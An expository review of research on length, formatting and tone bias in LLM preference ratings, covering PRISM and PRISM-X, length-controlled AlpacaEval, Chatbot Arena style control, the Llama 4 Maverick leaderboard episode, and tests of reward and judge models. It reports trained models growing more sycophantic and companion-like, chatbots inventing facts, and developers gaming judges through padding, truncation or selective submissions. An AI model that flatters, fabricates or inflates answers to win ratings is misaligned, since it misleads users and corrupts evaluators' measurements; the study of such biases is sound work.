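Participants do differ in how much they favor longer answers. On a standardized scale, Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If the individual weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* reports the same share. Six conversations per person aren't enough to identify who these participants are. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weight on length from each, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. A developer who knows that one user in eleven dislikes longer answers, but can't tell which users do, could therefore reasonably give everyone longer answers.

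### What a model learns from these ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025 to try models trained on the 2023 ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimization to make two new versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model by Meta. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a short numerical code for each participant so that it could adapt to that person. Without knowing which model was which, participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a model whose instructions contained a description of the participant.

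After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the personalized version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized version 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. Training on people's ratings produced models that those people liked better two years later. Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and the personal code added about 1.5 points, consistent with the small benefit from personal information that Chen and colleagues found.

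Training also made the models wordier. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, or roughly sixty words, against 306 for the original. Each additional 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose the answer. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by a factor of

$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$$

The odds of choosing the pooled version were 1.31 times those of choosing the original, so length could account for most of its early advantage. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it fits what Kirk and colleagues found when they adjusted for length. The pooled version's lead shrank sharply, while the personalized version kept a significant lead.

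A judge model then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy (excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement) was 0.50 points higher in the trained models. Relationship-seeking (acting as a companion and claiming shared experiences) was 0.63 points higher. Participants gave higher ratings when either trait was stronger, even after adjustment for length. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

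Flattery was only part of what happened. The trained models also gave more specific answers, by 0.46 points, and participants rewarded specificity about twice as strongly as sycophancy. Most people would call the added specificity an improvement. Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery and artificial companionship could harm users over months or years, and they cite other research to that effect, but their own experiment lasted under an hour, too short to measure such harm.

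The participants' stated wishes had barely changed. When Kirk and colleagues showed them the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Some people in the original survey had asked for a model that "Challenges my biased views", but the trained models avoided disagreement more than before. The averages in PRISM-X can't show whether the people who asked for a challenge also rewarded agreement, so the apparent conflict between what people say and what they reward may reflect differences between people.

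### Truth as a wish and as a reward

The instructions from 2023 are a third kind of evidence from the same people, since participants wrote them freely before they saw any answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, the only value requested by at least a quarter of them. Kindness and friendly help came next at 23%, just ahead of usefulness and politeness.

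On the sliders, factuality averaged 89 out of 100, but only half the participants mentioned truth when they could write anything they liked. Creativity averaged 70, but only 9% mentioned creativity or curiosity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such short replies capture what first comes to mind, and that people may leave out what they take for granted. A person's stated preferences can therefore look quite different depending on how a researcher asks for them, even before they are compared with ratings.

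Participants' differing ideas of truth could also affect their ratings. Some appealed to procedures such as peer review, and many wanted the model to admit when it was unsure. If an answer about a disputed medical treatment lays out three viewpoints, a participant who thinks truth requires hearing every side may score it highly, while one who wants the expert consensus may find it evasive, even if both set the factuality slider to 95. An equation with a single weight on factuality would not predict both scores.

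Participants also disagreed about how human a model should seem. About 15% mentioned the subject. Of these, 57% wanted models to be more human-like and 33% rejected the idea, some of them calling it creepy or fearing that it would replace human relationships. Training a model on pooled ratings will tend to favor the larger group's preference, which may partly explain why relationship-seeking rose in PRISM-X.

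These percentages are approximate. One researcher coded all the replies, and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The scheme also had no separate category for brevity, so the results don't show how many people asked for short answers before the conversations began.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked facts in 50 randomly chosen conversations. Most of the exchanges concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions, but twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. The errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. In two cases the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, deliberately tested the model and caught it inventing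 things.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often people reward errors, but they illustrate how a person may want the truth, know that she wants it, and still reward a false answer because she can't tell that it is false. Discussions of self-insight usually miss this possibility. If longer answers also seem more factual to her, as they did to participants in PRISM, her wish for facts could lead her to reward length.

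### Why the statements and ratings differ

Poor measurement has the best direct support as an explanation for why the survey failed to predict weights on the text features. When Chen and colleagues replaced word counts with human perceptions, the same people's stated priorities went from predicting nothing to predicting ratings. That shouldn't have happened if participants simply had no insight into what they liked. However, the perceptions were averaged over many people, so they may have done better partly because they were less noisy than word counts for single answers. Chen and colleagues also tried combining all twelve text features in whatever proportions best matched people's perceptions. The result was 0.42, between the other two measures, but the data couldn't clearly separate it from either.

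The case for poor self-insight rests mainly on the reasons people gave for their choices. Participants who found an answer helpful tended to say they chose it for its helpfulness. Their reasons had very little relation to the answer's length, even though length had the largest weight in the scores. Length may have made answers seem informative without participants noticing. Longer answers may also have been more informative, in which case the participants' accounts were accurate and complete. Participants reported their perceptions and reasons together, after the conversation, so the two may match closely partly because people tried to be consistent.

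Context matters too. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose when participants wrote longer messages themselves. One person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as average weights varied between people. Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants could not express any of this with a single slider for "AI language models" in general, which supports Wang and colleagues' decision to ask about each intent separately. However, roughly two thirds of PRISM's conversations were about values or controversies, so its averages may not apply to someone who mostly wants emails edited.

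Some of the gap may not need a psychological explanation. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in back-to-back tasks, and their top choice was the same in both only 69% of the time. A survey completed before the conversations is unlikely to match the ratings more closely than that.

PRISM doesn't establish a conflict between statements and ratings on length, the feature with the most weight, because nobody asked participants beforehand how long they wanted answers to be. Their feedback comments came after they had seen some answers, and those comments agreed with the ratings to a degree. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to settling the question. Researchers would ask people about both broad qualities and concrete ones such as length, then show them answers in which the two vary independently. Some answers would need to run well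 past fifty words.

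## AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena: leaderboards that had to correct for length

PRISM limited its models' answers to about fifty words, but public leaderboards set no such limit, and longer answers tended to win. So in 2024 researchers adjusted two of the best-known leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, to estimate how each model would have done if its answers had been no longer than its opponent's.

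### A judge model that preferred longer answers

AlpacaEval started as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early chat model. It consists of 805 requests that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's online demo. For each request, the model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, write an answer. A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these 805 probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

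AlpacaEval's developers randomized the order in which the judge saw the two answers. They did not correct for length, because the data they analysed showed that people preferred longer answers to a similar degree as the judge. That was reasonable for a development tool, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, anyone could raise a model's rank by making it write more.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much asking for longer or shorter answers changed a model's win rate. They ran several models with no extra instruction, then with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and then with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time when told to give detail and 22.9% when told to be concise. The instruction to give detail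 raised the win rate of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above a version of GPT-4 that scored 15.8%.

Wang and colleagues cited AlpacaEval when they wrote that reward methods encourage longer answers. These results support that claim for AlpacaEval's judge. They can't show whether users also prefer longer answers, because nobody asked the people who type such requests how long an answer they want.

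### Predicting the result at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe that directly, so they predicted it from the comparisons that the judge had already made. They began by fitting an equation to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the tested model}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + \ell + d)}}$$

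Here $m$ reflects how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, $\ell$ depends on how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $d$ adjusts for how well the request suits the baseline. The length term levels off, so once the answer is much longer, extra words make little difference.

They then set $\ell$ to zero for all 805 requests, left $m$ and $d$ as they were, and recalculated the probabilities. The average of the new probabilities is the length-controlled win rate. Suppose that for one request $m$ is −0.4, $d$ is 0, and $\ell$ is 0.6 because the tested model wrote more. The three terms add up to 0.2, which gives the tested model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

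| Win rate (%) before → after length control | Told to be concise | No extra instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |

Asking a model for detail still raises its score after the correction, but by much less. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include information that a concise one leaves out. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if the models' developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

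They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orders. The improvement just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the likeliest explanation is that AlpacaEval's judge favored long answers even more than Arena's voters did, since Arena did not yet correct for length and its voters liked longer answers too. Closer agreement with the voters doesn't mean the ranking is right, however. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard", since internet users may notice surface features more readily than factual errors.

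The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly every answer to a few characters and keep intact only those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The equation would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then limited the size of the length term, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

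### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Arena had a similar puzzle in the summer of 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, offered an explanation, which LMSYS published on 28 August 2024. They added four terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into ratings:

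$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The $r$ terms are the models' ratings. Each $z$ is a difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, bold passages or lists, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that voters appear to give that difference. The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (about 15 English words) becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

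Suppose that models A and B are equally good in substance, but A writes longer answers, and that the length term comes to 0.25 in A's favor. A then wins

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.25}} \approx 56\%$$

of the votes. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so this advantage is worth $0.25 \times 400/\ln 10$, or about 43 points. An ordinary ranking would put A 43 points above B, whereas one with style control would put the lead down to length and rate them equal. A gap of that size matters a good deal near the top. On 22 October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, only 37 points separated the first model from the 27th.

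The method can separate the effect of length from that of quality because the same model's answers vary in length. If A wins 56% of votes when its answer is longer and 44% when it is shorter by the same proportion, this suggests that voters favor length, whereas a 56% win rate in both cases suggests that they prefer A regardless of length.

When Li and colleagues fitted the new formula to Arena's votes, length had by far the largest weight of the four features, and formatting had only minor effects. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In the ranking for hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

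Answers kept getting longer despite the corrections for length. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the average Arena answer grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 between April and July 2025, and that the number of bold passages nearly tripled. This may be because better models had more information to include, or because developers kept training for votes. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, reported that the weights on style had stayed fairly stable over time.

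Tone also affected votes. In a post dated 22 April 2025, LMArena extended the method to "sentiment control". A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and a program counted the emojis. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and very positive answers beat them 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked for abuse with requests such as "Roast me". A single weight on each tone can't account for how a user's intent can reverse the usual preference for a cheerful answer.

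Arena's text leaderboard now shows the style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference, and Arena also publishes the ranking without style control. In August 2025 Arena went back to using the uncontrolled ranking as the default for answers based on web searches. It reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes differently there and that it made the change while it studied the difference. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It also began correcting for voters' tendency to pick the answer on the left, and for the advantage that models had when another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

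### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. A version labeled "Experimental" entered Arena in second place with a rating of 1417, but it ranked fifth under style control. The downloadable version was a different model and reached only about 32nd place, according to the news site Skila AI.

LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its rules for developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI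 scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

Style control caught only a small part of this. It moved the experimental version down three places, while the released version ranked about thirty places lower. Caoui's data suggest that the four style terms missed the experimental Maverick's tables and upbeat tone. It used both more often than any other Meta model he studied, and it also wrote the longest answers. After he adjusts for these and other features, the experimental Maverick does no better than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before. Arena's sentiment control also lowered the experimental version's rank.

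The tuned version may really have been better to talk to. In that case the ranking was accurate, but for a model that nobody could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a related problem: some companies had tested models on Arena privately and reported scores selectively. A company that tests several versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as from tuning, and no correction for style can remove that advantage.

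### Votes from people in the middle of a conversation

Arena's voters may never use the answers they judge. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collected votes from people who were already using a chat application. The application occasionally offered a comparison, which users could decline before seeing any answers. If a user accepted, her current model and another model both answered her latest message, with their names hidden. The conversation then continued from the answer she preferred, which gave her some reason to choose one she could use.

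These users also favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%, with ties making up most of the rest. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 moved up to tie for first.

Showdown weakens the suspicion that only hobbyists, or people with nothing at stake, vote for long answers. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons. Most requests were conversational, and only 12.4% concerned coding. The participants were still unusual in that nearly nine in ten had been to college, according to résumés held by Scale AI. A difference of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, and presumably arises mostly when the request leaves room for a long answer, so the 67% doesn't imply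 that an extra 1,500 words would improve a film recommendation.

Scale AI's equation also included the time each answer took to load, and slower answers did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but adds that the pattern may be due to something the equation left out. Users are unlikely to want slower answers for their own sake. By contrast, Caoui found that Arena voters liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, less than the models' benchmark scores would predict. He attributed this to their slowness, though his equation did not include speed. Like the weight on loading time, the weight on length may reflect some unmeasured quality.

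### Is length a bias or something voters want?

Arena's correction for position is uncontroversial because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer more useful. Correcting for length is more debatable because a longer answer may contain something the voter needs.

The case for removing the effect of length is strongest for AlpacaEval. One sentence of instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 64% without making it any more capable. Any user can type the same sentence, or ask for brevity instead, so a model's usual length is a poor guide to what it can do for someone who knows what they want. Leaving the effect in also gives developers a reason to lengthen every answer, including those for people who wanted a quick fact. Removing it seems to have brought the judge closer to human voters, and if so, the judge was not just reflecting a preference for length that people share.

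That last argument doesn't apply to Arena, where the voters are people. Caoui gives the best reason not to correct for length, which is that a thorough answer to a complicated question needs more words than a superficial one, so an apparent preference for length is probably in part a preference for completeness and accuracy. The ratings in Arena's formula account for some models being better overall, but they can't show whether a particular answer was longer because the model padded it or because it covered a case that its rival missed. Li and colleagues make the same point about style control, their own method. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more often correct, and style control then removes some of the credit for being correct.

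The correction can also favor short answers too much. A model that answers a request for a detailed travel plan with two lines deserves to lose the vote, but style control attributes part of the loss to length and so penalizes the model too little. Truncating answers on AlpacaEval was a way to exploit an extreme form of this bias.

An analysis on Liu's personal blog (2026) seems at first to support the view that length mostly reflects quality. Liu used about 98,000 Arena votes to predict the winning answer from eleven features of style, ignoring the answers' content. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, his equation ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, and word count was the best predictor. But in contests between models with similar overall win rates, the weight on word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. Better models write more, so word count may have predicted wins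 mostly because it indicated which model was better.

But the overall win rates already include any effect of length, so Liu would count a wordy, weaker model and a terse, stronger one as evenly matched if they had the same win rate. In such a pair, the wordy model's length makes up for its weaker substance, so length will look unimportant even if voters care about it a lot. The 76% drop therefore probably overstates how much of the length effect was really due to quality.

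Caoui's estimates also show that voters differ widely in how much they value length. The average weight is 0.69 for each standard deviation of length, or roughly 1,200 tokens. If two otherwise equal answers differed by that much, an average voter would choose the longer one about twice as often as the shorter one. The standard deviation of the weight across voters is 1.10. If the weight follows a bell curve, as his method assumes, about a quarter of voters would prefer the shorter answer. In PRISM, where answers were around fifty words, the estimate was 9%. More people may well lose patience as answers grow from a paragraph to several pages, though the two studies used different methods. Most of Caoui's voters cast only one or two votes, so his estimate of the spread relies heavily on the assumptions in his equation. When he assumed that everyone had the same tastes, the average weight was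 only 0.09.

On average, length helped for every kind of request that Caoui examined, including casual conversation. In the 2024 survey, however, most respondents said they wanted concise answers for leisure. The results may differ because casual conversation and leisure are not quite the same category, and because Arena's visitors are more technical than most users. It could also be that people say they prefer concise answers but choose longer ones.

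For Arena, the gap between a model's ratings with and without length control is best read as an upper limit on length bias, since it also includes the value of any useful content in the extra words. Neither rating helps the quarter of voters who may want shorter answers, because the formula gives length the same weight for everyone. A developer choosing a default answer length has some reason to look at the uncontrolled ranking, while a buyer who will specify the length has more use for the controlled one.

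Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length. A useful trial would need to lengthen some answers with padding and others with substance, because voters might reward the added substance and reject the padding. Researchers have already run similar tests on reward models by rewriting the same answer in different ways.

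## Reward models tested with rewritten answers: padding and jargon

A reward model that scores long answers higher than short ones may be rewarding length, or something that long answers tend to contain. If the long answer on sleep outscores the single sentence, the two scores can't show whether the extra advice, the headings or the word count made the difference. Thousands of scores wouldn't settle it either if the same features kept occurring together. The equations for PRISM and Arena adjusted for measured features, but other differences between the answers could still explain the results.

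A reward model is easier to test than a voter because it can score any text any number of times, so a researcher can change a single feature of an answer and see whether the score changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the answers, but a model told to lengthen an answer may also correct a mistake or smooth the prose. To control for this, GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it. For length, it made the answer longer and then shortened the longer version. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, since any general polish from rewriting should be present in both.

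The rewriting can change more than the feature being tested. The paper's example of padding, the forty-one-word sentence on exercise, also recommends half an hour a day, mentions the hormone cortisol, and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". A reward model might score this version higher because of the extra facts, and a person might dislike it because of the jargon.

### How often reward models and people disagreed

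Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data from the developer Skywork, and three judge models. They used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena to test length, structure and jargon. To test flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion a model could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers and took the majority as the human preference.

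They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model, or the human majority, prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority disagree. Here is a made-up example with five pairs:

| Pair | Reward model prefers | Human majority prefers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | padded | short | yes |
| 2 | padded | short | yes |
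| 3 | padded | padded | no |
| 4 | short | padded | yes |
| 5 | short | short | no |

The model's skew is 3/5, or 60%, and the human skew is 2/5, or 40%. The two disagree on pairs 1, 2 and 4, so the miscalibration is 3/5, or 60%. The skews differ by only 20 points because the disagreement on pair 4 goes in the opposite direction and partly cancels out the other two. An ideal reward model would have a miscalibration of zero, and its skew would match the human skew, which need not be 50%.

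The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. They scored the padded answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

The reward models thus had no general liking for jargon, yet their miscalibration on it exceeded 50%. Suppose a model picked the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, but did so at random. It would disagree with people in

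$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 49\%$$

of pairs. On jargon, then, the reward models matched people no better than random choices would have.

By contrast, reward models and people preferred the structured version about equally often. The reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. They also chose the flattering version at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, so similar overall rates can hide frequent disagreement. The judge models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

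The human raters also disagreed with each other, so it would be unfair to compare the 39.4% with zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how closely the votes agreed after excluding ties and three-way splits. Those figures imply that a single rater's vote differed from the majority about 22% of the time on average, and 28% of the time for length, even though that vote was included when determining the majority. The reward models were still clearly worse than a typical rater, but by less than a comparison with zero would imply.

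### Whose preferences the raters expressed

The raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They judged pairs of answers that the researchers had chosen, in reply to questions from other people, so a rater who saw a technical answer couldn't know whether the person asking was an engineer. This mattered more because the researchers asked GPT-4o for one version aimed at "a technically proficient audience" and another that a non-expert could easily understand. Most raters preferred the version for non-experts, as one would expect of a general audience. The result doesn't show that specialists would choose the same way about their own work.

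Three of the researchers did the ratings for vagueness themselves, because the questions were about research on language processing. They presumably knew which version was supposed to be worse, so I would put less weight on the vagueness results.

Longer answers tended to win Arena votes, but when answers were padded in rewriting, people chose the shorter version about two times in three. Arena's longer answers could contain more substance, while the padded ones mostly repeated the same content. This fits the view that Arena voters were rewarding the added content rather than the length itself. The raters who judged the padded answers may also have read more carefully than Arena's visitors do, because they had to justify each choice in writing.

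### Training data and a partial repair

A reward model can learn to favor any feature that was more common among the winning answers in its training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was in list form, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time.

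They then returned to the rewritten pairs and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with being chosen. Correlation is more useful here because the two answers in a pair differ mainly in one respect. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people mildly avoided the features that the models favored. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences.

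That explanation doesn't fit jargon well. The reward models chose jargon slightly less often than the training data had, so they hadn't exaggerated its popularity. People, however, rejected jargon far more often in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers. Many winning answers in the training data may also have used technical terms because the question was technical, and the reward models may not have learned to tell those questions from others.

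Changing the training data is a better test of its influence. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with the original winner marked as preferred over the padded or jargon-filled answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0.

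Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 18 to a rise of 11. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the models had been no more skewed than people.

The length result is a little disappointing. In a version of the training that combined length, jargon and vagueness, the models' skew toward the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, but their miscalibration on length again fell by less than four points. They chose the longer answer less often without getting much better at recognizing when people preferred it. This may be because the answer with the added feature always lost in the new training pairs, which can teach a model that padding is bad but not when a longer answer is worth reading.

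### Correct solutions, short and long

A reward model that has learned to penalize length can score a correct answer too low because it is long. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with school mathematics, where a longer solution can still be correct. For each problem, a small language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words on average, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477. The study then measured how often five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. If length has no undue influence, the two rates should be equal.

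None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, built on a language model called DeBERTa, usually picked the correct solution when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise, so it seems to have been choosing the longer text. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length.

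This test uses correctness as its standard instead of the human majority used in the earlier test. A reward model may reasonably prefer a concise solution to a wordy one if both are correct. The failure is that adding words to a correct solution can stop it from scoring higher than an incorrect one. Such scores would poorly serve a student who asks for every step, and a developer who used them in training could pass the problem on to the next model.

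Fein and colleagues also offer a repair that needs no retraining. Just before it calculates a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged these lists for wordy correct solutions and for concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length one. The result, $p$, is the direction in which wordiness moves the numbers. They then removed that direction from every answer:

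$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In two dimensions, for example, if $p$ is (1, 0), removing the component along $p$ turns an answer represented as (3, 4) into (0, 4). This method narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions in both kinds of reward model, without making them less accurate on concise ones. It also reduced a bias against admitting doubt. Before the method was applied, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method did not work well for flattery, which apparently doesn't correspond to a single direction.

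### Wrong labels in the tests of reward models

Developers usually check a reward model against a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is already labeled. If those labels favor longer answers, a reward model with the same bias can score well. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of them made for reward models and judges. They collected the choices of 114 models on about 21,000 items. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones do. The researchers flagged an item as suspicious when the stronger models matched its label less often.

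One flagged item in the benchmark RewardBench asks about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled as better lists thirteen points, including that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The rejected answer is brief and accurate. The label came from GPT-4, which had scored the longer answer 7 or 8 out of 10 and the shorter one 5 or 6. In another item, the user asks for the errors in a short text to be corrected. The preferred answer adds a ten-point explanation and introduces new errors, while the rejected one gives only the corrected text.

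The audit also found many labels that were wrong in the other direction. RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to catch reward models that score style above substance, includes a hard set that pairs a very short preferred answer with a detailed, formatted answer containing a planted error. Some of the short answers are too short to be useful. For the question "How do you make escargot?", the preferred answer is a one-sentence summary, and the rejected one is a full recipe with quantities and an oven temperature. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the items in the hard set of chat questions, compared with 5% across all the benchmarks.

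A flagged label is not always wrong. Some items have no clear best answer, and the method assumes that the strongest models are usually right. If those models all favor detailed answers, they will tend to reject labels that favor short ones, and the method will flag those labels too often. Another language model supplied most of the verdicts used to measure the method's accuracy, and it could have the same bias. However, the researchers reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, and I find it hard to defend the label on the escargot question.

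Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been trained on the benchmark items, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which. The finding also slightly weakens the case for the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used stable RewardBench scores to show that the reward models had lost no general quality. Most of RewardBench's labels appear sound, so a large loss would probably still have lowered the scores.

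### Judges and datasets with little or no length bias

Judge models differ as well. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five of them 50 pairs, each consisting of an answer and a version nearly three times as long that was meant to add no new facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge model | Preference for the longer version |
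|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise version slightly more often than the padded one. Its score of −0.12 means a lead of only six across 50 pairs, which could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama probably isn't. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete answer with roughly the last 60% cut off. Each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Claude's result on the padded pairs doesn't come from a blanket preference for short answers.

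Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose with the same content, choosing the formatted version in 73% to 97% of 30 sampled pairs. Two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time. The Prolific raters, by contrast, liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did. Because there were only two annotators and the questions were different, it remains unclear how much people like lists for their own sake.

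*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training dataset of the same name, offers some evidence against length bias. The researchers generated five candidate answers to each of 5,000 requests and had a reward model pick the best. It picked the longest candidate for 30.8% of requests, and the winning answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. The researchers conclude that length was not the dominant factor.

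That seems right, but chance alone would select the longest of five candidates 20% of the time, and the reward model picked it about one and a half times as often. Because one language model wrote all five candidates, they may have been too similar in length for a preference to show. No people took part in the choice. The reward model was the same Skywork model that agreed with so many flagged labels. It was also one of the five reward models in the mathematics test, all of which showed some effect of length.

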